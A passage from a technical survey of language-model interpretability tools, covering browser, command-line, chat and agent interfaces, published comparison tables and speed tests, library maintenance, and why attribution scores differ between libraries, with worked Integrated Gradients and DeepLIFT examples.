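|---|---|---|
| Learning Interpretability Tool | Any model that the user connects to it | Yes |
| LM Transparency Tool | GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, plus any that the host adds | Yes |
| Neuronpedia | Models with features in its database | Yes |
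| Interpreto's gallery | Six fixed models | No |

Google researchers published the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) in 2020. LIT displays a dataset alongside the model's predictions, so users can look for patterns across many examples. In 2023, Sarti and colleagues, who develop another library, considered LIT less convenient for studying a few sentences because its advanced interface takes time to learn. They also noted that it had no built-in support for Hugging Face models, so users had to write Python code to connect one. Newer versions may have better support.

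The LM Transparency Tool, from Meta, is a better fit for a single sentence. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, describe how it works. For this task, the user would take these steps:

1. Select GPT-2 from a menu and enter the sentence.
2. Click the triangle above the last token. The tool draws a diagram of the connections that contributed most to the prediction, from the input tokens up to the final layer.
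3. Click a line, such as one from "Mary" to the last token. The tool shows which attention head is most responsible for it.
4. Click a circle on the diagram to see the logit lens's top tokens at that point.

This makes it easy for users to notice things they weren't looking for. In one example, a small OPT model completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732. Clicking on the MLP in layer 10 shows that the MLP promotes numbers above 32, which leads the model to give an end year later than the start year.

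The user can change the model, the text and how important a connection must be to appear in the diagram. With a low threshold, the diagram might connect several words to the prediction, and with a high one only "Mary". The attribution method is fixed, so users need another tool to check the result with a different method, such as Integrated Gradients. Tufanov and colleagues chose this method partly for its speed, which they put at about 100 times that of typical patching.

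To repeat the analysis, another person needs the sentence, the threshold and the numerical precision. The tool's configuration file lists the available models and the maximum text length, but users set the threshold and precision on the page itself, so they have to write these down. Researchers who want to analyse a whole dataset can call the same functions from Python.

Tufanov and colleagues say the interface makes inspecting models faster, but they support this with worked examples rather than measurements of how quickly people find an answer.

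### Ready-made explanations

Interpreto's website is a gallery of explanations that Poché and colleagues computed in advance. A visitor chooses a task, a model, a dataset, a method and one of the available examples. The six models include GPT-2, but the visitor can't enter the sentence about Mary and John.

However, each explanation has a button that opens a short program for producing it, which the visitor can copy into a notebook and use with different text. The website is therefore a good way to see what the methods produce before installing anything, and the program is a better record than a screenshot.

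Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone uses the gallery to debug a model that recognises emotions. The highlighted words look plausible, but the learned concepts suggest that the model confuses fear with sadness, which turns out to be because two data sources number the emotions differently. The scenario is an illustration rather than a user study. They also cite another team's use of Interpreto in industry as evidence that it is accessible, but one team's success doesn't show how easily others would learn it.

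A feature's page on Neuronpedia shows which tokens activate that feature, but not how much each word contributed to "Mary". Neuronpedia can also display circuit-tracer's graphs for Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic says that Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, added this function. The graphs are of limited use for the Mary and John task because they treat attention as fixed.

### Hosting and links

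A live browser tool needs a computer that keeps the model in memory. GPT-2 small is about 500 MB and runs on an ordinary laptop. A model with 30 billion parameters, the largest size Tufanov and colleagues tested, needs 60 GB for its weights alone at two bytes per parameter. That is too much for most personal computers, so someone has to pay for a server. This is one reason public tools offer a limited choice of models. Interpreto's gallery avoids the expense because no model runs when a visitor opens a page.

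Users with private data may need their own copy of Neuronpedia. SourcePulse's *neuronpedia by hijohnnylin* describes a demo version that people can install on their own computers. By default, the demo runs models on public servers, so text that users enter probably still leaves their computers. Users can also install Neuronpedia's server for running models, which is a separate program.

The main advantage of a browser tool is that people can share findings with a link. A colleague can open a feature on Neuronpedia, or a labelled circuit from circuit-tracer, without installing anything. But the link works only while someone maintains the website, and what it shows may change after an update. A link to the LM Transparency Tool's public demo is less useful as a record, because Tufanov and colleagues describe sharing the tool, not a particular result. Researchers who publish a link should also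 save the underlying data.

### Inseq in the terminal

With a command-line tool, the user types one command that contains all the settings. Inseq's command takes the model, the attribution method and the sentence. It prints the scores in the terminal and can save them as a JSON file, which other programs can read, or as an HTML web page. Users need to be comfortable with a terminal, but they only have to write Python for things the command has no option for, such as a new quantity to explain.

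The command line is most useful for large numbers of examples. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 relies on the recipient's name in 1,000 similar sentences. If entering and reading one sentence in a browser takes 30 seconds, the full set takes more than eight hours. Inseq can process the dataset unattended with one command, although Integrated Gradients with 50 steps still requires 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes. If she is interested in only part of each output, she can limit the calculation to those tokens.

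She would probably use the HTML page to check a few sentences by eye, because 1,000 coloured tables are too many to study. For the full set, she could write a short script that calculates the average score of the recipient's name from the JSON file. The script would have to find the name in each sentence, because its position can vary.

According to Sarti and colleagues, Inseq's JSON files also contain metadata about where the scores came from. With this metadata, the command and the package versions, another researcher has a good chance of repeating the analysis. Each command starts a new program, so there is no hidden state from earlier notebook cells.

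### CircuitKIT's YAML files

CircuitKIT finds influential heads and MLPs, not words, but it shows how a command line can handle a longer experiment. The user writes the settings in a YAML file, a plain text format with one setting per line. This version, adapted from an example by Seth and colleagues, looks for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and tests it:

```yaml
model: gpt2
task: ioi
discovery:
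  algorithm: eap-ig
  level: node
  sparsity: 0.3
  n_examples: 128
evaluate:
  pillars: [patching, ablation, stability]
  n_stability_runs: 3
```

The command `circuitkit run pipeline.yaml` runs the whole experiment. To try another algorithm, the user changes one line of that file. Keeping the file in Git lets colleagues see which setting differed between two results. Two versions of a notebook are harder to compare because the file mixes code with results and cell numbers.

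Because a mistake in a batch run can waste hours of computing, CircuitKIT has a separate command that checks a dataset before the run. It tests, for example, whether the two prompts in each pair have the same length and whether the model usually gives the right answer. It rates the dataset green, yellow or red and suggests corrections.

The YAML file in Seth and colleagues' example omits package versions and the random seed, which determines which examples the program draws. When they ran EAP-IG with three different seeds on GPT-2 small and the IOI task, each pair of circuits shared, on average, 80% of their combined components. Someone who repeats the experiment with another seed should therefore expect a similar but not identical circuit.

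The CircuitKIT paper also shows why a summary isn't enough. The tool's printed summary of an EAP-IG run on GPT-2 small and IOI gives an ablation score of 0.33, but the paper's comparison of algorithms gives 0.70 for the same method, model and task. The summary lists the model, task, algorithm and circuit size, but not the number of examples, the seed or the type of ablation, so readers can't tell from it why the scores differ. The CircuitScores file contains the settings used to find the circuit, and researchers should publish it with the scores.

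### Looking at command-line results

The command line is a poor way to explore. A user who notices something odd about the word "store" can click on it in a browser, but in a terminal she has to run another command or open the saved file in a different program.

Some libraries use the command line for the calculation and a browser for the results. CircuitKIT can save a circuit as a web page with a zoomable diagram and a slider that hides weak connections. It also has an interactive dashboard and can show two circuits side by side. According to SourcePulse's *circuit-tracer by safety-research*, one circuit-tracer command can compute a graph, save it as JSON and open it in a local web page, where the user can label its features.

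The three interfaces can also share files. A circuit that CircuitKIT finds in a notebook works on the command line without conversion, and vice versa. A researcher could therefore explore one sentence in a notebook, run the final version on 1,000 sentences from a YAML file, and publish the diagram as a web page.

### Asking questions in a chat

KnowThyself replaces code and menus with a chat. Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *KnowThyself*, describe how it handles a question:

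1. A language model called the orchestrator rewrites the question and prepares any input that is missing.
2. A router compares the question with descriptions of the available tools and picks the closest match.
3. The chosen tool analyses the model.
4. The orchestrator explains the result in plain language, next to an interactive chart.

The router selects from four tools. BertViz displays attention weights, TransformerLens examines layers and heads, BiasEval tests for toxic or biased output, and the fourth tool searches research papers. Users can upload their own models or choose GPT-2, BERT or Llama 2 13B.

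In one example, a user asks how a model attends to the word "she" but doesn't give a sentence. The orchestrator writes one about Maria going to the library, and TransformerLens computes the attention weights. This is convenient, but the answer depends on a sentence that the user didn't choose. To repeat the analysis, someone would need the question, the generated sentence, the name of the selected tool and its settings.

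KnowThyself would have trouble with the question about Mary and John. None of its four tools is an attribution library like Captum or Inseq, so it would probably respond with attention weights, which show which tokens a head attends to. Tufanov and colleagues warn that these weights may not reflect how much a token influences the output. An expert would know the difference, but a beginner might take the chart as a direct answer, especially with a fluent explanation beside it.

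Prasai and colleagues say the chat makes interpretability accessible to people without technical expertise, but they report no user study or other evaluation to support this. A fair test would give beginners the same questions in the chat and in a notebook, then compare their speed and accuracy.

KnowThyself can run locally, which keeps private text off other companies' servers. But its orchestrator, Gemma 3 27B, has about 200 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so explaining a small model this way takes far more computing power than running it.

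### Tools for AI agents

AI agents, which are language models that can use software, need results in a form that a program can read. Many of them call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for this purpose. Rudrendu Paul's *NeuronScope* is a small example of a tool that people and agents can both use. A person can type this command:

```
neuronscope trace gpt2 "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" --json
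```

An agent can request the same analysis through MCP and, according to the README, gets the same JSON document. A researcher can therefore check an agent's work by running the command herself. If a request fails, the agent gets a structured error message and can try something else.

NeuronScope uses TransformerLens to rank attention heads and neurons, so it can't show the user which words mattered. It ranks heads by direct logit attribution. In the README's example, GPT-2 correctly names Tokyo as the capital of Japan. Head L9H8 adds 4.07 to the Tokyo logit, and L10H7 subtracts 1.48. L10H7 also lowers the correct answer's logit in the IOI task.

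The ranking of neurons is less informative because it uses the size of their activations, and a very active neuron may have no effect on "Tokyo". The LM Transparency Tool instead ranks neurons by their contribution to the current step.

The README lists other limitations. NeuronScope's circuit command removes one component at a time, so it misses effects that depend on several components together. NeuronScope also does not limit model size or running time, so an agent could overload the computer by requesting a model that is too large. In August 2026 the project had one star on GitHub, so other people have probably not tested it much.

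Other projects give agents more control. *chuk-mcp-lazarus*, by chrishayuk, provides MCP tools for extracting activations, training probes, steering a model's output and removing components. Neuronpedia's developers have also prepared their code for AI agents. The project's README, copied on ecosyste.ms, includes an example in which a single prompt to Claude Code produced a new app that runs the model on Neuronpedia's server.

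A fixed JSON format makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing. NeuronScope's sample output records the prompt, the model and the format's version number, but not the TransformerLens version or whether LayerNorm was folded into the weights. NeuronScope uses HookedTransformer, which folds by default, but Paul plans to replace it with the newer bridge, which doesn't. The same command could then give different head scores under the same format version, unless he turns folding back on or corrects for its absence.

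## What comparison tables, speed tests and maintenance records show

Most published comparisons of interpretability libraries come from people who built one of the libraries. Interpreto, CircuitKIT and TDHook each appeared with a feature table comparing the new library with its rivals. The NNsight and TDHook papers also include speed tests. Release records and usability scores are less biased, but they cover different questions and leave out many libraries.

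### Interpreto's tables

Poché and colleagues compare Interpreto with four other attribution libraries. In their comparison, "interactive view" refers to generated text, and "granularity" refers to scores for tokens, words or sentences.

| Library | Classification | Generation | Faithfulness metrics | Interactive view | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
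| Captum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ferret | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Inseq | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| SHAP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only Interpreto has a "yes" in every column, but the entries for Captum and Inseq in the last column are doubtful, because Captum can score phrases or whole sentences and Inseq can merge the scores of word pieces. Poché and colleagues may have meant something narrower, such as a single setting that switches between the three levels. They probably didn't overlook what Inseq can do, because Inseq's lead author, Gabriele Sarti, is also an author of Interpreto.

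The second table covers learned features, with a column for each of the four steps from collecting activations to scoring features, plus one for metrics and one for an installable package with documentation. Interpreto again has credit in every column. NNsight, nnterp and TransformerLens share a single row, with credit only for collecting activations and for packaging. This hides differences between them, since nnterp has a built-in logit lens and NNsight leaves such methods to the user. Interpreto relies on NNsight to collect activations.

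### CircuitKIT's table

Seth and colleagues compare CircuitKIT with three general libraries, a circuit-finding library called Auto-Circuit, and two benchmarks for circuit-finding methods, MIB and InterpBench. They use "partial" to mean incomplete or experimental support.

| Library | Discovery algorithms | Evaluation checks (of 6) | Applications | Custom data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
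| NNsight | About 1, partial | About 1, partial | 0 | No |
| Captum | About 1, partial | About 1, partial | 0 | No |
| Auto-Circuit | 2 | About 2, partial | 0 | No |
| MIB | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| InterpBench | 0 | About 1, partial | 0 | No |
| CircuitKIT | 6 | 6 | 7 | Yes |

The first column is conservative, because Seth and colleagues count only the six well-tested algorithms of their thirteen. The next two columns favour CircuitKIT by definition. The six evaluation checks are CircuitKIT's own, so a rival gets no credit for a test that CircuitKIT lacks. "Applications" counts only modules that read CircuitScores, CircuitKIT's format for the shared results record, so a library that prunes or edits models using another format would score zero.

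The "no" for custom data is also easy to misread. TransformerLens users can patch activations between any two prompts they write. Unlike CircuitKIT, though, TransformerLens doesn't convert a data table into prompt pairs or generate the corrupted prompt. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that users can program discovery, evaluation and intervention in both TransformerLens and NNsight. CircuitKIT itself runs on TransformerLens, which has a zero in every numerical column. The table leaves out circuit-tracer, which also finds circuits.

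### What a tick can show

Poupart says he chose the table's columns "to highlight the tdhook library's strengths". One is support for TensorDicts, the format TDHook is built on, and NNsight is the only one of its six rivals with a tick in that column. But Captum has more ready-made methods than TDHook (over 35, against over 25), and automated tests cover 99% of the code of Zennit, another attribution library, against 95% for TDHook.

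Poupart gives pyvene a zero for ready-made methods, although it supports distributed alignment search. He also gives NNsight a zero, but later writes that it "bundles interpretability routines". Counts like these depend on whether a library must provide a method as a single command or only document how to build it.

A tick in a comparison table is evidence that a function existed when the table was made. It doesn't show whether the function gives correct results, runs on the user's model or is easy to use. It also doesn't show how much the library offers. Interpreto's tick for attribution metrics, for example, stands for two metrics. A cross is weaker evidence that a function is missing, because the function may exist under another name or fall outside the table's definition.

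The tables also go out of date. Dumas was right in November 2025 that TransformerLens reimplemented each architecture, but version 3.0 changed that five months later. Tables are therefore more useful for finding candidates than for choosing between them, and users should check the current documentation for the two or three functions their project needs.

### NNsight's speed tests

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NNsight against TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit, a set of tools for tracing and editing activations. They measured how long each library took to load a model and to run activation patching on one batch of 32 IOI sentences, using a computer with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. The table gives the times in seconds.

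| Library | Load GPT-2 XL | Load Gemma 7B | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT-2 XL | Patch Gemma 7B | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took about 2.5 to 3.4 times as long as NNsight to load a model, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. On the two larger models, the patching times of all four libraries were within 10% of one another. On GPT-2 XL, TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others to patch, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues don't explain why.

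They conclude that people with their own hardware should choose a library by usability, features and compatibility. The figures mostly support this. With Llama, TransformerLens adds about 15 seconds per session, which hardly matters if the session lasts an hour.

A second test compared the same hardware with NDIF, the remote service, on OPT models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that NDIF is faster from about 3 billion parameters, but this is true only if loading time is included. Patching alone was slower on NDIF at every size, and took 2.74 seconds instead of 1.89 for the largest model. Setup took 0.4 seconds on NDIF instead of 23.7 because the model was already in memory. Since each batch runs 0.85 seconds faster locally, a researcher with suitable hardware would recover the loading time after about 28 batches, assuming that each batch is a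 separate request. The comparison is irrelevant to the many researchers who have no such hardware.

In a simulation with up to 100 users of Llama 3.1 8B, NDIF's median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users because requests waited in a queue. NDIF was about as fast as Petals for ordinary predictions and much faster for patching.

### Memory tests and newer versions

The NNsight comparison has no memory figures. Poupart took an introductory example from each rival library's documentation, rebuilt it in TDHook, and measured time, ordinary memory and GPU memory. The examples were Integrated Gradients for Captum, an intervention for NNsight and saving activations for TransformerLens. He tested more than a hundred variations in settings such as model size and batch size.

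TDHook ran Integrated Gradients up to twice as fast as Captum when the user wanted to explain several outputs. Captum used memory efficiently but computed the gradient of one output value at a time, so it slowed down with larger batches. TransformerLens needed extra memory to convert the model, and larger models needed more. Poupart couldn't reproduce the TransformerLens example exactly, because that library had modified the model.

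Poupart compared each rival library only with his own, TDHook, and used a different task each time, so these results don't rank the rivals against one another. He also found that TDHook needed about half as much disk space as TransformerLens. That could matter on a shared cluster with a storage limit, but disk space is a poor indicator of how fast an experiment will run.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either set of tests since TransformerLens 3.0 was released. The new bridge probably loads models faster than the old version did, because it doesn't convert the weights, but its effect on patching speed is harder to guess. NNsight has also changed how it runs the user's code. The published times are therefore a poor guide to the speed of current versions of either library.

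### Releases, licences and dependencies

A library that suits a project today may stop working after an update to PyTorch or Transformers, unless someone maintains it. The table gives the latest known releases as of October 2026, though newer ones may exist.

| Library | Latest known release | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | 0.9.0, 17 April 2026 | PyTorch |
| TransformerLens | 3.1.0, listed in early May 2026 | PyTorch, Transformers |
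| Inseq | 0.7.1, 6 March 2026 | Captum, Transformers |
| NNsight | 0.8.4 | PyTorch |
| nnterp | 1.3.0 | NNsight, Transformers |
| Transformers Interpret | April 2023 | Captum, Transformers |

The last column matters because, for example, an incompatible change in NNsight could break both nnterp and Interpreto. Seth and colleagues have verified CircuitKIT only with TransformerLens 2.18.

Stated version requirements are often too loose to show whether a library will work. Poché and colleagues say Interpreto requires Transformers 4.22 or later. Version 4.54 meets that requirement, but its new output format caused silent bugs elsewhere. A maximum version or a list of tested versions would be more informative.

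Licences matter mainly to companies, which need a separate agreement to use CircuitKIT commercially.

### A change of maintainer at TransformerLens

The number of listed contributors is a poor guide to how many people maintain a project, because someone who fixed one error years ago may still be on the list. Much can depend on one person. For example, Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, ran TransformerLens when version 2 came out. He announced in *TransformerLens 2.0* that the project would follow semantic versioning, under which changes that break users' code should come only with a new major version number. The same release dropped HookedSAE, a recently added tool for sparse autoencoders, at the last minute, and its users were referred to SAELens.

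Meyer designed most of version 3 but then had to step back. Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026 and released the new version two months later. The handover seems to have gone well, partly because the two men happened to have worked together in an earlier job, where Meyer introduced Larson to the library. Larson had also been contributing since the autumn of 2025, and Meyer remained available to help him finish the release.

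If nobody had been ready, the delay would also have affected CircuitKIT and SAELens, which rely on TransformerLens, and circuit-tracer, which uses it by default. Larson's planned tool for drafting adapters would reduce the work, but someone would still have to review the drafts and decide what goes into a release.

### Scoring usability

Le and colleagues devised a method that scores libraries against criteria fixed in advance instead of relying on a developer's own list of features. Each library receives 0 to 5 points each for active maintenance, interaction with its community and documentation. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to six libraries for explaining models that classify time series, such as heart recordings.

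| Library | Last update | Maintenance | Community | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGN-XAI-2 | December 2025 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| TSInterpret | November 2025 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| time_interpret | September 2025 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Quantus | July 2025 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| tsCaptum | November 2024 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| XTSC-Bench | October 2023 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Keeping the three scores separate is useful because a single average would obscure cases like XTSC-Bench, which has excellent documentation but had gone two years without an update. The method also applies the same questions to every library, so nobody can add a column that only one of them could fill. The person giving the scores should still have no stake in any of the libraries.

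Four of the six libraries have nearly the same scores, so the scoring method is better at identifying neglected projects than at choosing between well-maintained ones. It also doesn't measure how many people use a library. SIGN-XAI-2 has full marks but only six stars on GitHub, compared with 631 for Quantus. The scores don't show whether a library's explanations are right, either. Peter and colleagues found that the same explanation method can give substantially different results in different libraries.

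None of the six is a main library for transformers, although tsCaptum wraps Captum. Scoring Captum, Inseq, NNsight and TransformerLens this way would take much less work than a speed test, but someone would have to repeat it regularly. A score from before February 2026 would not reflect the change of maintainer at TransformerLens.

### Libraries for common tasks

Library authors' recommendations of rival libraries deserve more weight than the ratings they give their own. Poupart recommends Captum for its large choice of attribution methods, pyvene for large sets of interventions defined in configuration files, and NNsight for models on NDIF. He also considers TransformerLens and Inseq better suited to work on language models than general libraries are. The table below contains the same recommendations and adds tasks he doesn't cover. Each recommendation in the table is based on a documented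 function, not on a test showing that the library does the task best.

| Task | Library | Relevant function |
|---|---|---|
| Score chosen phrases in a prompt | Captum | The user can mark features and supply realistic substitutes |
| Score the influence of earlier output tokens | Inseq | Scores cover both the prompt and the text generated so far |
| Explain a text classifier by word or sentence | Interpreto | Supports classifiers and several levels of granularity |
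| Patch the queries, keys or values of one attention head | TransformerLens | Separate hooks for each |
| Run one experiment on several model families | nnterp | Uniform names for more than 50 model variants in 16 families |
| Study an open model too large for local hardware | NNsight | Remote execution on NDIF, if NDIF hosts the model |
| Repeat an intervention at many layers, or train one | pyvene | Interventions defined as lists, with trainable directions |
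| Explain a system made of several networks | TDHook | Handles multiple inputs and outputs |
| Train a sparse autoencoder | SAELens | Several types of SAE, saved with their settings |
| Find and test a circuit of heads and MLPs | CircuitKIT | Thirteen discovery algorithms and six checks |
| Trace learned features on one prompt | circuit-tracer | Graphs of transcoder features, with interventions to test them |

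## Whether two libraries give the same numbers

Tests of the same method in different libraries have found both identical scores and large differences, though people who choose a library for its features or speed often assume the scores would match. Some differences come from how a library computes an explanation, and others from how it runs the model.

### Five methods on a heart recording model

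Peter and colleagues, whose usability scores appear above, also ran the same explanation methods in different libraries. They trained a network to recognise right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from twelve-channel ECG recordings. It was a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in a signal, not a transformer.

In one comparison with matching settings, plain gradients, occlusion, feature ablation and deconvolution (a variant of the gradient method) gave identical scores across libraries. Integrated Gradients gave different scores in TSInterpret, which calls Captum, and SIGN-XAI-2, which calls Zennit, although both used a baseline of zero and 50 steps.

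For each of 443 test recordings, the researchers measured the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The average correlation was −0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, and no recording had a correlation above 0.5.

The tools agreed somewhat better on the most important points. The top 5% of points from each tool had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of points in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.26. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share about 41% of their points, compared with 5% by chance.

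In the example Peter and colleagues show, only the Zennit-based scores highlight the M-shaped wave that cardiologists use to recognise the condition. This makes the Zennit-based result more plausible, but the network may have relied on another part of the signal. Peter and colleagues don't explain the disagreement or report whether each tool's scores add up to the change in the model's output, which would have been a quick check for a faulty calculation.

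### Choosing the points for Integrated Gradients

Two correct versions of Integrated Gradients can differ because they approximate the integral at different points. Take f(x) = x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The gradient is 2x, its average along the path is 1, and the exact score is therefore 1. A library that uses five steps divides the path into five equal parts and takes one gradient from each:

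| Rule | Points | Gradients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left endpoint | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Midpoint | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Right endpoint | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.2 |

The right-endpoint score is 50% higher than the left-endpoint score, even though the model, baseline and number of steps are the same. The circuit-finding method EAP-IG also uses right endpoints. This is why its four-step estimate in the earlier example was 9, while midpoints would have given the exact value of 8.

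The rule can also change which input looks most important. Suppose f = x₁² + 1.1x₂, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. The exact scores are 1 for x₁ and 1.1 for x₂. With five right endpoints, x₁ scores 1.2, which is higher than x₂'s unchanged 1.1.

More steps reduce the error. With 50 steps, the right-endpoint rule gives 1.02 for x², and the left-endpoint rule gives 0.98. Errors may be larger in a real network, where gradients can jump, but the choice of rule alone probably doesn't explain a rank correlation of −0.14 at 50 steps.

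Captum's convergence delta compares the sum of the scores with the change in f. It would reveal the error for x² with right endpoints, because the score is 1.2 and f changes by 1. It can miss errors that cancel. If f = x₁² − x₂², right endpoints with five steps give scores of 1.2 and −1.2. Both scores are wrong, but their sum is 0, which matches the change in f.

### DeepLIFT and the softmax function

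Two libraries can also give different numbers because one of them contains a mistake. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, found a mistake in Captum's version of DeepLIFT while testing attribution methods on small models with known behaviour.

DeepLIFT compares the model's activations on the real input with those on a baseline. At each nonlinear operation, it replaces the gradient with the change in the operation's output divided by the change in its input. For x² between 0 and 1, this ratio is 1, so DeepLIFT gets the exact score without taking steps along a path.

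The DeepLIFT paper suggests explaining a classifier's logits instead of its softmax probabilities, then normalising the scores by subtracting each input's average score over all classes. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and input A adds 1 to both logits, while input B adds 2 to the first and nothing to the second. For the first class, A scores 1 and B scores 2. Each input's average over the two classes is 1, so the normalised scores are 0 for A and 1 for B. A's score of 0 is sensible because raising both logits equally doesn't change the probabilities.

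Lee and colleagues report that Captum did the opposite, applying a normalisation step when the user explained probabilities and omitting it when the user explained logits. They tested this on a model in which some inputs add the same amount to every logit. Their error measure was zero if DeepLIFT gave those inputs no importance.

- Captum's default treatment of probabilities had an average error of 62.9.
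- Explaining the logits without normalisation reduced the error to 0.991.
- Explaining the logits with normalisation reduced it to 0.

Captum's versions of Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling had no measurable error on the same model. But DeepLIFT's error varied widely between five random versions of the model, with a standard deviation of 80.5. On networks that Lee and colleagues trained for the same task, it was only 0.002. A developer who tested DeepLIFT on an ordinary trained network could have missed the problem.

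It is unclear whether Captum has fully fixed this. When a model calls softmax as a function, Captum's newer source code splits it into an exponential, a sum and a division, and appears to leave out the disputed normalisation. PyTorch models can also contain softmax as a module, and a change to the rule for modules is unconfirmed. Users can avoid the question by explaining the logits and normalising the scores themselves.

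Explaining the logits may not be enough for a transformer, because every attention block contains a softmax. In a 2020 discussion copied in Lightrun's *pytorch captum large deeplift delta with bert explicit softmax init*, a user described running DeepLIFT on a twelve-layer BERT model that classifies film reviews. The gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output, which should be zero, was 1,294,020. After a change to the softmax normalisation, the gap fell to −8.5, which is still far from zero, and the token ranking became similar to that of Integrated Gradients.

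### Operations that a library doesn't recognise

DeepLIFT implementations also have to identify which operations are nonlinear. Many keep a list of PyTorch modules and use the ordinary gradient for any operation not on the list. If x² isn't on the list, then for an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the library uses the gradient at 1, which is 2, and returns a score of 2 instead of 1.

*Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for tangermeme, a library that analyses DNA models, describes a test comparing tangermeme with Captum. The test used a convolutional network with two outputs and a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines. For the first output, tangermeme and Captum gave identical scores.

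The second output included a custom nonlinear layer that tangermeme didn't recognise. Its scores missed the correct total by 0.66 to 1.40, and tangermeme displayed a warning. After the user added the layer to tangermeme's list of recognised layers, the gap fell to around 0.0000001, which is rounding error.

Captum's check produced a false alarm for the first output. It showed gaps (convergence deltas) of 2.3 to 3.8, even though the scores matched tangermeme's. The user had supplied a function that corrects the scores for DNA letters, and Captum applied it before checking the total. Without this function, the gaps were close to zero. So a large convergence delta can mean that the method failed, or that the scores were corrected before the check and no longer have to add up.

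Captum's newer code recognises many operations outside modules, including matrix multiplication and the GELU function used in GPT-2's MLPs. This should make DeepLIFT more accurate on transformers, but updating Captum can also change the scores for a model that hasn't changed. Anyone comparing Captum's DeepLIFT with another library's should report the Captum version.

### How the update to Transformers 4.54 broke experiments

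Even if two libraries compute explanations the same way, one may read or change the wrong activations. This happened after Transformers 4.54 made Llama and Qwen layers return bare tensors instead of tuples, as described earlier. Existing code that used `output[0]` to take the tensor out of the tuple then got only the first text in the batch.

Suppose a researcher steers Llama-3.1-8B by adding a vector to `output[0]` for a batch of 32 texts with 14 tokens each. The layer's output is a tensor of 32 × 14 × 4,096 numbers. The code changed all 32 texts before the update but changes only the first after it, so the average effect falls to about 1/32 of its former size. PyTorch gives no error because the vector can be added in both cases. If the researcher tests the code on a single text first, it works correctly because the batch contains only that text.

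Other code fails visibly. A script that selects the last token of every text in `output[0]` may stop with an error because the tensor now has one dimension too few. Dumas, who reported the silent bugs, doesn't estimate how many experiments they affected.

Captum has had a similar problem. Between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0, the gradients passed to DeepLIFT's rules changed from tuples to tensors. According to a GitHub bug report, the rule for max pooling, an operation common in image models, still took the first entry and so used only part of the gradient.

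The effect of Transformers 5 on existing experiments is unclear. The new version may have changed other output formats, so researchers should rerun a known example before using old code with it.

### The checks in nnterp

Nnterp runs four checks when it loads a model. Dumas says they caught the 4.54 problem on the first day. The checks are quick because they test general properties and don't need a second copy of the model, but this also limits what they can find. The errors in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

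| Check | An error it could miss |
|---|---|
| Outputs have the expected shapes | Nnterp reads a different activation of the same size |
| Attention weights sum to one | Nnterp lists the attention heads in the wrong order |
| Interventions change the model's output | The intervention takes place in the wrong layer |
| Skipping layers preserves causality | The values are wrong, but no information flows in a forbidden direction |

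The second check applies only if the user has turned on access to attention weights. Dumas doesn't define causality for the fourth check, but in a decoder-only model it normally means that a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones.

He calls the checks sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness, and warns that subtle errors may remain in how components are named or attention weights are accessed. Nnterp runs Hugging Face's own code, so its main risk is attaching the wrong label to a correct number. Users can run the same tests on their own models with one command.

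### What TransformerBridge's tests compare

TransformerBridge often recomputes attention with its own code, so its developers also have to check the numbers. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes a set of tests in several phases:

| Phase | Comparison |
|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge and Hugging Face's model, with raw weights |
| 2 | The bridge and the old HookedTransformer, with raw weights |
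| 3 | The bridge and HookedTransformer, both with LayerNorm folding and the other old changes |
| 4 | The bridge's generated text, rated by how predictable GPT-2 Medium finds it |
| 5 and 6 | The old weight changes, tested one at a time and in combination (optional) |
| 7 | Models that also take images |

Phase 1 matters most for new work because it uses the original model as the reference. Phases 2 and 3 help people who want to move old experiments to the bridge. The developers skip these two phases for architectures whose hooks have different shapes in the two systems.

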